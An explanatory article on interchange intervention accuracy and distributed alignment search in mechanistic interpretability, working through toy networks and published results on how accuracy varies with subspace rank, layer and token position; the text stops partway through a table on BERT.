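# Interchange intervention accuracy as a function of subspace rank, layer and token position

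## What interchange intervention accuracy measures and how a subspace is learned

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how well a simple algorithm describes the computation inside a neural network. A researcher proposes that the network computes some intermediate quantity on the way to its answer, then copies the part of the internal state that supposedly holds this quantity from a run on one input into a run on another. IIA is the share of trials in which the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The measure comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. It is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one.

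Ordinary test accuracy cannot show which algorithm a model uses, because different algorithms can give the same answers. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, prompted Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer yes only if a price falls between two given amounts. They wrote down four algorithms that solve this task perfectly. One checks the price against both amounts. Another compares the price's distance from their midpoint with half the difference between them. These two algorithms give the same answers, but they imply different results when someone changes an intermediate value by hand.

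### Hidden states and sites

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. Layers then update these vectors in turn, and the network computes its prediction from the final vectors. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Most of the experiments intervene on the residual stream.

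A site is one layer combined with one token position. Alpaca has 32 layers, so a prompt of 80 tokens has 2,560 sites, each with a hidden state of 4,096 dimensions.

### Interchange interventions

The high-level model is the hypothesised algorithm with its named variables. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives a simple example, an algorithm that adds three numbers X, Y and Z by first computing P = X + Y and then P + Z. On the input (4, 2, 8), P is 6 and the output is 14. On the input (3, 8, 7), P is 11 and the output is 18. If the first is the base input, which the algorithm processes, and the second is the source input, an interchange intervention on P runs the algorithm on the base but sets P to 11, its value on the source. The output becomes 11 + 8 = 19, which is not the correct sum for either input.

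The same operation on a network takes two runs. The researcher first runs the source input and records the hidden state at a chosen site. The researcher then runs the base input, overwrites all or part of the hidden state at that site with the recorded values, and lets the remaining layers finish. The trial succeeds if the network now outputs 19. A network that added Y and Z first could fail this test even if it gave correct sums on every ordinary input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, note that this method has an advantage over adding noise or inserting constants because the network produces the copied values on some input.

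An older technique trains a probe, a classifier that predicts a variable from hidden states without intervening on them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but whether the network uses it is a separate, causal question, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) stress in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) report in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* that editing a hidden layer until the probe outputs a new value often fails to change the network's predictions to match.

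### A variable spread over two neurons

Which part of the hidden state should the researcher copy? The obvious candidates are individual neurons, meaning single entries of the vector. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a very small network why this can go wrong. The network computes the conjunction "p and q" from two inputs x1 and x2, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

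`H1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2`

`H2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2`

`O = H1 + H2 − 1.8`

An output O above zero counts as "true". 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. O is 0.08 on (1, 1) and negative on the other three inputs, so the network gets all four inputs right.

The high-level model stores p in one variable and q in another, and outputs "true" when both are true. We can test whether H1 holds p by using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. With p copied from the source and q kept from the base, the high-level model outputs "true". In the network, copying H1 from the source changes it from −0.34 to 0.60 while H2 stays at 0.94, which gives O = −0.26 and the answer "false". Judged by this trial, the network does not implement the algorithm.

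The problem is the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates, and the first, 0.94·H1 + 0.34·H2, equals x1 exactly. If the researcher copies this coordinate and then undoes the rotation, the hidden state becomes (0.60, 1.28), O becomes 0.08, and the network outputs "true" as predicted. The hidden layer does represent p, along a direction that combines both neurons. Each neuron helps store both p and q, which the literature calls a distributed representation.

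### Learning which subspace to copy

In this toy case the right direction follows from the weights. In a real network nobody knows it in advance, and it may take several directions to hold one variable. Let W be a matrix with d rows and k orthonormal columns, that is, columns of length one at right angles to each other. The columns span a k-dimensional subspace of the hidden state, and k is its rank (some papers call it intervention size). The intervention is

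`h′ = h_base + W Wᵀ (h_source − h_base)`

The bracketed term is the difference between the two hidden states. Multiplying it by W Wᵀ keeps only the part in the subspace. Adding the result to the base state replaces its k coordinates in the subspace with the source's and leaves the other d − k unchanged. *ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting language models by editing their hidden states, uses this form of the operation. For the conjunction network, d is 2, k is 1, and W is the single column (0.94, 0.34).

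When k equals d, W Wᵀ is the identity matrix and h′ is the source's hidden state. This full swap involves no learning, since every choice of W gives the same result. Muratore and Mathis regard it as a rather crude baseline because one residual-stream vector carries many variables and a full swap moves all of them.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds W by gradient descent. It starts from a random W, performs the intervention on many pairs of base and source inputs, and adjusts W to reduce the loss

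`L(W) = Σ CE( network's output after the swap, high-level model's output after the swap )`

where the sum runs over the pairs and CE is the cross-entropy. For a single correct answer, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to it. The loss serves as a smooth substitute for IIA, which only counts matches and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow.

The network's own weights stay frozen, so DAS cannot train the network to do the task. A flexible enough search may still exploit accidental structure, so researchers also run DAS on randomly initialised networks as a control. DAS trains a modest number of values. For a hidden state of 512 dimensions, a full rotation matrix has about 262,000 entries, and Geiger and colleagues point out that a two-dimensional subspace needs only about 512 × 2.

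Training learns only W. The researcher supplies the high-level model and the input pairs, and chooses k, the layer and the token position. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS still requires a manual search over k. Wu and colleagues observe that this would in principle take 1,024 separate runs for a hidden state of 1,024 dimensions, and they built a variant that learns the rank along with the rotation. To choose a position, Mueller and colleagues try a few hand-picked tokens at every layer and keep the best. An IIA figure therefore applies to a particular rank, layer and token position, and is often the best of several training runs. Geiger and colleagues, for example, report the highest of three random starts.

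Copying a linear subspace makes sense only under the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode human-interpretable variables as directions or flat subspaces of their hidden states. Broad evidence supports this hypothesis, and *ReFT* lists successful subspace interventions on grammatical gender and number, mathematical reasoning and the attributes of entities. If a network instead encodes a variable along a curved surface, even the best W may give an imperfect IIA. Some extensions of DAS drop the linearity assumption and replace the rotation with a nonlinear alignment map. The alignment map is the invertible function that the researcher applies to the hidden state before copying coordinates.

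### What a score means depends on the pairs

With W fixed, computing IIA is a matter of counting:

`IIA = (pairs on which the network's output matches the high-level model's) / (all pairs)`

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines IIA more generally as an average over a probability distribution of interventions, and the researcher picks the distribution. For example, if the base and the source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary test accuracy.

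The choice of pairs matters because many interventions should change nothing. If base and source both have p true, copying p leaves the predicted answer where it was, and a network that ignored the swap would score a success. The IIA obtained with no intervention at all is the baseline accuracy. Mittal and colleagues correct for it by reporting

`(IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline)`

which is 0 for a swap that does no better than leaving the network alone and 1 for a perfect one.

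The conjunction network is small enough to check completely. It has four possible inputs and so 16 pairs of base and source. In four of these pairs the predicted answer differs from the unchanged one. Another useful group, which overlaps with the first, consists of the four minimal pairs, in which base and source differ only in the variable under test, here p. The weights above give these counts of correct outputs:

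| What the researcher copies | All 16 pairs | Rescaled score | 4 pairs whose answer should change | 4 minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron H1 | 15 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| Both neurons (full swap) | 12 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| The rotated direction (rank 1) | 16 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Copying H1, the wrong choice, gives an IIA of 15/16, or 94%, which looks like a nearly perfect alignment without the 75% baseline. Rescaling lowers it to 0.75. The one failure among the four pairs whose answer should change is the trial worked through above.

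The full swap shows a weakness of the rescaled score. Its IIA equals the baseline, so it rescales to zero, even though the swap has a large effect. It produces the predicted new answer on three of the four pairs whose answer should change, and it wrongly changes the answer on three pairs where it should stay the same. Reporting the two groups separately would distinguish this case from a swap that does nothing.

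The full swap has perfect accuracy on minimal pairs. The base and source agree on q, so copying q along with p doesn't lower accuracy. Success on minimal pairs is good evidence that the copied part contains the variable, but not that it contains nothing else.

The same arithmetic determines how to interpret an IIA of 60%. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only pairs whose predicted output differs from the unchanged one. The baseline is then zero, and 60% would mean that the swap produced a specific new answer in six trials out of ten, which is a strong result when the network could have output any word in its vocabulary. In the price task of Wu and colleagues, where the answer is yes or no, a random rotation scores about 0.50 for the two hypotheses about the bounds and about 0.60 for the other two. One of those other two is the midpoint hypothesis,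 so an IIA of 60% would be no evidence for it. The baselines differ because the hypotheses differ in how often an intervention flips the label.

Their best scores show how much the correction can matter. The hypothesis with a single variable for the lower bound reaches 0.90, and a hypothesis that stores the whole bracket as one variable reaches 0.72. Against floors of 0.50 and 0.60 these rescale to 0.80 and 0.30, so a gap of 18 points becomes one of 50. (A random rotation is a slightly different floor from no intervention, since it does disturb the hidden state.)

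The ceiling can also be lower than 1. Alpaca answers only 85% of the price questions correctly, and a high-level model that always answers correctly will mostly disagree with it on the rest. Wu and colleagues find that task accuracy generally limits IIA, though a swap can sometimes put the network in a better state than its own, as in the 0.90 result above. Mueller and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding every pair in which the network gets either input wrong.

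Floors also vary between tasks within one benchmark, as two variables in *MIB* show. The first is the carry in two-digit addition. With 17 + 25 as base and 30 + 47 as source, copying the absent carry should turn 42 into 32. Copying the carry between random pairs should change the sum only half the time, so Mueller and colleagues mix random pairs in equal parts with pairs that always require a change. An intervention that changes nothing should therefore score about 25%. Muratore and Mathis measured 26% for the carry with a random subspace, and 33% for a variable in the multiple-choice task. A score of 35% is thus nine points above the floor for the carry but only two above it for the multiple-choice variable.

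Even with a low baseline, a high IIA can't distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same outputs. Suppose a network answers multiple-choice questions, and a researcher wants to know whether a site holds the position of the correct option or its letter. If every question labels its options A to D in order, copying either variable gives the same answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore change the letters and the position together. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, the base question has options labelled X, C, P and A, with the second one correct, and the source has K, B, Q and D, with the fourth one correct. The network should answer A if the copied subspace holds the position and D if it holds the letter. If the swap has no effect, the answer remains C.

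*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) gets a similar separation by working backwards from the desired output. To test for the sequence "bdac", it corrupts the first and third symbols to make the base and the second and fourth to make the source. Neither input contains the full sequence, so the network can produce it only by combining the uncorrupted symbols from both.

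Pairs whose answer should stay the same are also useful, even though they raise the baseline. For a task about the attributes of cities, Mueller and colleagues balance the data so that half of the interventions should change the output and half should not. Copying a city's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent but not to one about its language. An intervention that copies all of the city's attributes gets the first question right and the second wrong, and a test set containing only pairs whose answer should change would not reveal this error.

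## How accuracy changes with the rank of the subspace

The same site can give very different accuracies at different ranks. Two points on the curve of IIA against k require no training. At k = 0, IIA equals the baseline accuracy, and at k = d, the intervention is a full swap. In between, IIA depends on the subspace that the search finds.

IIA does not always rise with the rank k of the subspace, even though a larger subspace can hold more of the variable. In the conjunction network, IIA over all 16 pairs is 75% at k = 0, 100% at k = 1 and 75% at k = 2.

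### An example with XOR

Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates. The first two hold binary variables A and B, respectively. The third varies from input to input but has no effect on the output. The network outputs A XOR B, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 otherwise. A researcher wants to know whether the state holds A, so the high-level model predicts that each interchange will produce (A from the source) XOR (B from the base).

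For example, if the base has A = 1 and B = 0 and the source has A = 0 and B = 1, the network outputs 1 on both. Copying A alone should change the output to 0 XOR 0 = 0, and copying the first coordinate does that. Copying the first and third coordinates gives the same result, because the third has no effect. Copying all three also brings in the source's B, so the network outputs 0 XOR 1 = 1 instead of 0.

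If A and B are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2, the full swap succeeds only when the two inputs have the same B, which is true for half of all pairs. Leaving the network alone also succeeds for half of all pairs, those where the inputs have the same A.

| k | Best choice of coordinates | IIA on random pairs | IIA on minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | A | 100% | 100% |
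| 2 | A and the unused coordinate | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | all three | 50% | 100% |

The drop in accuracy at k = 3 disappears on minimal pairs, as it did for the full swap in the conjunction network. A researcher who tests only on minimal pairs can therefore choose far too large a rank and see no loss of accuracy. The result at k = 2 also depends on a good search, because a subspace made up of A and B, without the unused coordinate, scores only 50% on random pairs.

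### Rise, plateau and fall

The same reasoning gives the general shape of the curve. Suppose the variable under test occupies *a* directions of the hidden state, the other variables that affect the output occupy *b* directions, and the remaining *d* − *a* − *b* directions have no effect. For simplicity, assume that all these directions are at right angles to each other.

When k is less than a, the subspace cannot cover the whole variable. At least a − k of the variable's directions keep their base values, so the later layers receive a mixture of the base and source values. IIA rises with k as the source value's share of the mixture grows. Once k reaches a, the subspace can cover the whole variable and fill any spare dimensions with unused directions, so IIA stays at its maximum until the unused directions run out at k = d − b. Beyond that point, the subspace must include at least k + b −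 d of the b directions that other variables need. If the test pairs differ in those variables, IIA then falls, reaching the value of the full swap at k = d.

In the XOR example, a = 1, b = 1 and d = 3, so the plateau runs from k = 1 to k = 2. The conjunction network has no unused direction, and its plateau is the single point k = 1.

This describes the best IIA that any subspace of rank k could reach. On the plateau, a larger subspace can always contain a smaller one that works, so the best IIA cannot drop there. If a measured curve drops at a rank where the state should still have spare dimensions, the search for the subspace is more likely to be the cause than the network.

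*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) estimates that about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, matter causally on generic text. If all of them mattered in a given experiment, the plateau for a variable with a single direction would end near k = 315, which counts that direction and the roughly 314 dimensions that don't matter. In practice the plateau probably extends further, because the intervention copies only the difference between the source state and the base state. Copying a direction along which the two never differ has no effect, even if that direction matters on other text. Prompts built from one template differ in few respects, so they should produce long plateaus, and minimal pairs may produce no fall in accuracy at all.

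The size of the effect can rise and fall with k even where IIA stays flat. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measure the effect as the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. They prove that, to first order (treating the output as a linear function of the change in the state), the effects of swapping orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of the full swap. Some directions have positive effects and others have negative ones, so as k grows, the largest attainable effect increases while there are positive directions left to add, then falls when only negative ones remain.

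One of their examples is a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 896-dimensional hidden states. At the last state before the output, swapping a single direction learned by DAS moves the log odds three times as far as swapping the full state. To first order, swapping the other 895 directions must therefore move the log odds back by about twice the effect of the full swap. IIA can fail to show this at all, because it measures only whether the answer changes, and on many pairs the full swap already changes it.

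### How much freedom the search has

A higher rank also gives gradient descent more subspaces to choose from. The matrix W has dk entries. Requiring its columns to have length one and to be at right angles removes k(k + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. Turning the columns within the subspace they span changes W but not the intervention, which removes another k(k − 1)/2. What remains is

`dk − k(k + 1)/2 − k(k − 1)/2 = k(d − k)`

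This is the standard dimension of the set of all k-dimensional subspaces, known as the Grassmannian, and *ROSETTA* (2026), a paper on aligning representations of different kinds of data, uses the same count. It is symmetric in k and d − k, since choosing which dimensions to copy is the same as choosing which to leave alone. The maximum is at k = d/2. For a hidden state of 4,096 dimensions, as in Alpaca, the numbers are:

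| k | Free parameters, k(d − k) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,095 |
| 32 | 130,048 |
| 128 | 507,904 |
| 512 | 1,835,008 |
| 2,048 | 4,194,304 |
| 4,095 | 4,095 |
| 4,096 | 0 |

A search at half the width (k = 2,048) has about a thousand times as many free parameters as a search at k = 1, so its success is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples, each with a one-word answer. That gives about five examples per free parameter at k = 1, but about 210 free parameters per example at k = 2,048. Testing on held-out pairs detects a subspace that has memorised the training pairs, but not one that relies on an accidental regularity of the network, because that regularity is present on the test pairs too.

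Rank also affects the starting point of training. A random subspace of rank k copies, on average, a fraction k/d of the difference along any given direction. At k = 1 this is 1/4,096, so an untrained W barely changes the variable, and training has to find the right direction almost from scratch. At k = d/2, an untrained W already moves every variable about halfway from its base value to its source value. If the later layers switch answers near that midpoint, a slight adjustment of W may be enough to change the output.

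Apart from any risk of overfitting, a success at k = 1 is a more specific finding than one at a higher rank, because it means that one number per hidden state is enough to control the variable. A success at k = 2,048 means only that some half of the state is enough, and that half may also contain much other information. The small parameter count at k = 4,095 does not make a success there more specific, because copying all but one direction is nearly a full swap.

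A variable with many possible values may need a high-rank subspace. But a researcher who reports only a result at a rank of half the width leaves open whether a much smaller subspace would have worked equally well.

### Ranks on the hierarchical equality task

Geiger and colleagues measured IIA at several ranks on the hierarchical equality task. The input is a sequence of four objects w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is "true" if (w = x) = (y = z), that is, if both pairs match or neither does. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C). They represented each object as a random vector and trained a three-layer feed-forward network until it solved the task perfectly on training and test data.

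The high-level model has two intermediate variables, one for w = x and one for y = z. It outputs "true" when they are equal, which is the opposite of XOR. The task is therefore close to the example above, and copying the second relation along with the first would do the same damage. DAS looks for two subspaces at right angles, each of rank k, so k can be at most half the width of the layer. At the first hidden layer the results were:

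| Width d | Rank k per variable | IIA, both relations | IIA, left relation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the column for both relations, accuracy rises with rank as expected, mostly at the lowest ranks. At width 16, going from one dimension to two adds nine points, and going from two to eight adds three. Each relation is a yes-or-no variable that could fit on a single direction. The score of 0.88 at k = 1 suggests that this network spreads it over more than one, although a rank-1 search that got stuck could produce the same score. Accuracy does not fall at the top ranks, even though the two subspaces then fill the entire layer (8 + 8 = 16 and 16 + 16 = 32). Each relation still fits into its own half, so neither swap has to disturb the other.

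These accuracies are the best of three random seeds, measured on the training pairs, and both choices tend to raise them. Measuring on the training pairs probably matters less, because there are 640,000 pairs and a subspace of a 16-dimensional layer has at most 64 free parameters, which leaves little room for memorising.

The variation between searches is more worrying. In the last column, at width 16 and k = 8, the alignment for both relations has an IIA of 1.00, so it must contain an eight-dimensional subspace that handles the left relation almost perfectly. Yet the search for the left relation alone, at the same rank, reached only 0.90. Unless the difference in test pairs explains the gap, the best of three runs failed to find such a subspace.

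Raising the rank did not increase IIA for every hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues also tested a high-level model whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. At width 16, its IIA stayed at chance level, with values of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.52 for k = 1, 2 and 8. All these figures are for linear alignment maps, and nonlinear maps can give quite different results on this task.

Their second experiment used BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional hidden states, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and about half the examples contain a negation. One high-level model has two variables, one for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. At layer 11, its IIA was 0.91 at k = 64, 0.92 at k = 128 and 0.86 at k = 256. The fall at k = 256 is consistent with crowding,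 since two subspaces of 256 dimensions take up two thirds of the state. The model with only the entailment variable takes up one third at that k, and its IIA rose from 0.97 to 0.99 to 1.00 over the same three values of k. A poorer search at k = 256 could also explain the fall, and the published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A wide subspace can give a high IIA for a variable because it contains simpler variables that determine it, as the BERT experiment also shows. At layer 9, subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions all gave an IIA of 1.00 for the entailment variable. Geiger and colleagues then froze each subspace and searched inside it for a subspace of half the rank that encodes the identity of the first word. This search reached an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The original subspace held the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, and swapping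 both words also swaps the relation. The same test on the equality network gave 0.50 to 0.51, so the subspace for w = x in that network does not contain the identity of w. Searching for simpler variables inside a successful subspace is a useful check whenever k seems larger than necessary to represent the variable.

### Learning the rank with a mask

Boundless DAS, the variant by Wu and colleagues that learns the rank, removes the need to try each k separately. It rotates the entire hidden state with a d × d matrix R, numbers the rotated coordinates from 1 to d, and gives each variable a contiguous block of them between a lower boundary l and an upper boundary u. Coordinate i receives the weight

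`m_i = σ((i − l)/β) · σ((u − i)/β)`

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is a temperature that controls how gradual the rise is. The intervention mixes the two states in these proportions and undoes the rotation:

`h′ = R⁻¹( (1 − m) ∘ R·h_base + m ∘ R·h_source )`

The symbol ∘ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. A whole number such as k has no gradient, but the weights change smoothly when a boundary moves, so gradient descent can adjust the boundaries together with R.

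Training starts at β = 50 and ends at β = 0.1. With boundaries at 0 and 400 and β = 50, coordinate 350 has a weight of about 0.73 and coordinate 450 has a weight of about 0.27, so the weights fall gradually over a hundred or more coordinates at the edge of the block. At β = 0.1, coordinate 399 has a weight of almost exactly 1 and coordinate 401 has a weight of almost exactly 0. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, which makes the operation an ordinary interchange intervention with a definite rank.

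They followed 100 training runs on Alpaca's price task. In the successful ones, each variable ended up with 5 to 10% of the hidden state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. IIA converged early and stayed stable while the block went on shrinking, which is what a long plateau looks like to a search that crosses it from the wide end. In the other runs the block shrank to nothing, and Wu and colleagues take this to mean that those sites had no significant causal role. (They ran the method at many combinations of layer and token.)

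A learned width of 300 dimensions shows that 300 dimensions are enough for the variable, so it is an upper estimate of how many the variable needs. The loss that Wu and colleagues give contains only the cross-entropy term, which hardly changes with the width on the plateau, so little pushes the boundary inwards once the swap works. As β falls, only the coordinates right beside the boundary still influence its gradient, and the boundary tends to stay where it is. Wu and colleagues also force all variables in a high-level model to have the same width, so a variable that needs few dimensions gets as many as one that needs more.

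Penalizing the width helps but does not remove the problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds a width penalty to Boundless DAS and looks for the subspace that separates a low frequency band of inputs from a high one in the Pythia family of language models. IIA was 1.0 for every model. The learned width was about 29 dimensions in the smallest, Pythia-70m, and about 12 in Pythia-1.4b, even though the larger model's hidden state is four times as wide. A single direction could be enough to separate two classes, so neither width is likely to be the minimum. Low-to-high and high-to-low swaps gave widths within one to four dimensions of each other. The estimate is therefore repeatable, but both runs used the same penalty and number of training steps (500), so they would probably stop before reaching the minimum in the same way.

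A researcher can test whether fewer dimensions are enough by rerunning plain DAS at smaller fixed ranks. If IIA holds at k = 4, a learned width of 12 was larger than necessary. If IIA drops, four dimensions may be too few, or training may have failed to find a suitable subspace, since smaller subspaces are harder to find from a random initialization.

### Ranks in recent experiments

In studies that test small ranks, accuracy sometimes plateaus very early. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) examines how a language model chooses which value applies in a given "mental space", a linguists' term for a context such as a belief or a hypothetical situation. In Qwen2.5-3B, DAS interventions had an accuracy of 0.883 at rank k = 1, 0.967 at k = 2, and 1.000 at k = 4, 8 and 16. Relative to a floor of 0.583, the accuracy of interventions built by hand, one dimension achieves 72% of the possible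 improvement and two achieve 92%. Four dimensions or fewer were enough in every model family tested, and one was enough in Pythia and Falcon3. These results are much stronger evidence for a compact variable than a single success at k = 16 would have been.

Small peaks in such a sweep deserve less trust. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applies DAS to stored hidden states and checks whether a swap changes a classifier's verdict on whether the model's answer was correct. The score is AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one, so it is not directly comparable with IIA. The paper reports a peak at one to five dimensions across its models. For GPT-2, the AUC was 0.751 at k = 1, 0.741 at k = 3, 0.762 at k = 5 and 0.735 at k = 32. These values span only 0.027 and fall, rise and fall again as k increases, so the curve may well be flat apart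 from noise.

One rank can also appear better than another only because it was trained for longer. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which studies addition and subtraction with numbers given as text or images, avoids this by comparing k = 16, 22 and 32 after the same number of training epochs.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran DAS on Llama2-7B with subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, out of 4,096. They evaluated it on their benchmark, *RAVEL*, which tests whether an intervention changes only one attribute of an entity. The Cause score is the accuracy on pairs whose answer should change, and the Iso (isolation) score is the accuracy on pairs whose answer should stay the same. Larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score. Accuracy on a test set with both kinds of pairs is a weighted average of the two scores, so the rank at which it peaks depends on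 the proportion of each kind.

For most attributes, the average of the two scores was highest at 512 or 2,048 dimensions, far above the ranks in the mental-space experiment. The attributes also have more possible values. "Country", for example, has 158 in the data, and the network has to produce the right one.

An intervention that did nothing would fail most Cause pairs and pass nearly all Iso pairs, so its average score would be around 50%. On entities held out from training, the full swap scored 40.5%, below this baseline, because it changes every attribute at once. Plain DAS scored 56.5%, only a few points above the baseline.

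In this benchmark, the loss for plain DAS contains only pairs whose answer should change, so nothing in training discourages the method from including directions that belong to other attributes. Huang and colleagues therefore also trained on pairs whose answer should stay the same. The average score rose to 60.1% on new entities, and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new prompts. This version also scored high with a subspace of only about 4% of the dimensions. The rank that a variable appears to need thus depends partly on the training pairs, and 2,048 dimensions for plain DAS is a poor guide to how widely the network spreads an attribute.

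A fixed total rank could put a hypothesis with more variables at a disadvantage, because each variable gets fewer dimensions. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests how models decide which of two metric lengths is greater. Its preferred hypothesis has two variables, the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, both on a logarithmic scale. A rival hypothesis has four variables, which store the components of the two quantities separately. With 1,024 dimensions in total, each variable gets 512 under the preferred hypothesis and 256 under the rival.

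The experiment therefore varies the total number of dimensions from 256 to 2,048, and the ranking of the hypotheses stays the same. The two-variable hypothesis with 1,024 total dimensions also has a higher IIA than the four-variable one with 2,048. Each variable has 512 dimensions in both cases, so the rank per variable cannot explain the difference.

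## How accuracy changes with layer and token position

The rank comparisons above keep the layer and token position fixed. Repeating the intervention at many layers and positions gives a grid of accuracies, which roughly shows where the network computes a variable, moves it, and merges it into the answer.

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which copies information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. In most language models, attention copies only from earlier positions to later ones, and the next-token prediction comes from the last position. A swap at some position after layer 5 can therefore affect the output only if the new values stay at that position through the remaining layers or attention in layer 6 or later copies them to a later position.

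These rules fix the values of some cells in advance. After the final layer, a swap anywhere except at the last position has no effect, so IIA equals the baseline accuracy. The same holds at every layer for positions before the first token on which base and source differ, because the two runs have identical states there. Any other value in these cells indicates a bug in the code.

### A grid worked out by hand

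Imagine a prompt of three bits A, B and C followed by an equals sign. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and it does this in three layers:

1. Attention copies A to the position of B, where the network computes P = A XOR B.
2. Attention copies P to the equals sign.
3. Attention copies C to the equals sign, where the network computes the answer, P XOR C.

The high-level model's only intermediate variable is P. The table gives the IIA of a full swap at each site. In each cell, the first figure is for random pairs and the second is for minimal pairs that differ only in A. A change in A always changes P.

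| | A | B | C | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 50% / 100% | 50% / 0% | 50% / 0% | 50% / 0% |
| After layer 1 | 50% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 50% / 0% | 50% / 0% |
| After layer 2 | 50% / 0% | 50% / 0% | 50% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| After layer 3 | 50% / 0% | 50% / 0% | 50% / 0% | 50% / 100% |

On random pairs, accuracy exceeds the 50% baseline only at the position of B after layer 1, where the network first computes P, and at the equals sign after layer 2, after attention has moved P there. After layer 3, the equals sign holds the answer, so swapping it brings in the source's C as well as its P, and accuracy falls back to 50%.

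Real grids are less tidy. A network may build up a variable over several layers, or keep copies of it at several positions.

### Present but no longer used

In this network, P is still at the position of B after layer 2, because layers add to the residual stream and nothing has removed it. A probe there would decode P perfectly, but swapping P has no effect because attention has already copied it and no later layer reads from that position. The drop from 100% to 50% in column B therefore marks the point after which the network no longer uses this copy of P, though the information may remain until the final layer.

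*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a large gap of this kind. It studies in-context learning, in which a few worked examples in the prompt show the model which task to do. At the last token of the examples, probes identify the task with 100% accuracy from layer 4 onwards. Yet swapping that token's state at layer 14 never made the model switch to the source's task, and the model still did the original task correctly in 95% of trials. Swaps at the separator and at the first token of the query also failed every time. The layer-14 result alone is compatible with two explanations. Later positions may have copied the task before layer 14, as in the toy network, or several positions may hold copies, so that a researcher would have to swap them together.

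Absorption is clearer in a network without a residual stream, because each layer replaces the previous state. Geiger and colleagues trained one such network, a feed-forward network, on the hierarchical equality task. With 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable, the IIA for the two equality relations was 1.00 at the first hidden layer, 0.57 at the second and 0.50 at the third. The network still answered every question correctly, so the later layers contained the information needed to answer, but swapping a linear subspace could no longer exchange one relation without the other.

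### The two uninformative corners

In the toy grid, four cells reach 100% accuracy on minimal pairs, compared with two on random pairs. The two extra cells are at opposite corners, and neither is evidence that the network computes P.

Interchange interventions work at two locations in any network that solves the task, whatever algorithm it uses. At the token A before layer 1, copying the state from the source is the same as typing a different A into the prompt, and the network must respond correctly to that. At the last token after the last layer, copying the state replaces the base's answer with the source's.

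Suitable pairs of base and source inputs expose swaps that only copy an input token or the answer. To rule out the input corner, a token other than the one at the site must make P differ between base and source. For a site at A, take A, B, C = 1, 0, 0 as the base and 1, 1, 0 as the source. P changes from 1 to 0, so the predicted output is 0, but copying A leaves the output at 1. To rule out the output corner, the source's own answer must differ from the predicted one. With the same base and 0, 0, 1 as the source, P and the predicted output are again 0, but the source's answer is 1, so a swap that only copies the answer fails.

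As a second check, the researcher runs the same grid for two rival high-level models, one whose only variable is the input token and one whose only variable is the answer. If a rival scores as high as the hypothesis in some cell, that cell does not support the hypothesis. This can happen even at low rank, because one direction may be enough to change an input word or turn a "yes" into a "no".

### Three layers of BERT

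The experiment of Geiger and colleagues on BERT covers one column of such a grid. BERT's attention runs in both directions, and its classifier uses only the final state of a special token placed before the text. They searched for subspaces only at this token, since a rotation matrix covering all the tokens would have been too large. They tried three of the 12 layers:

| Variables in the high-level model | k | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
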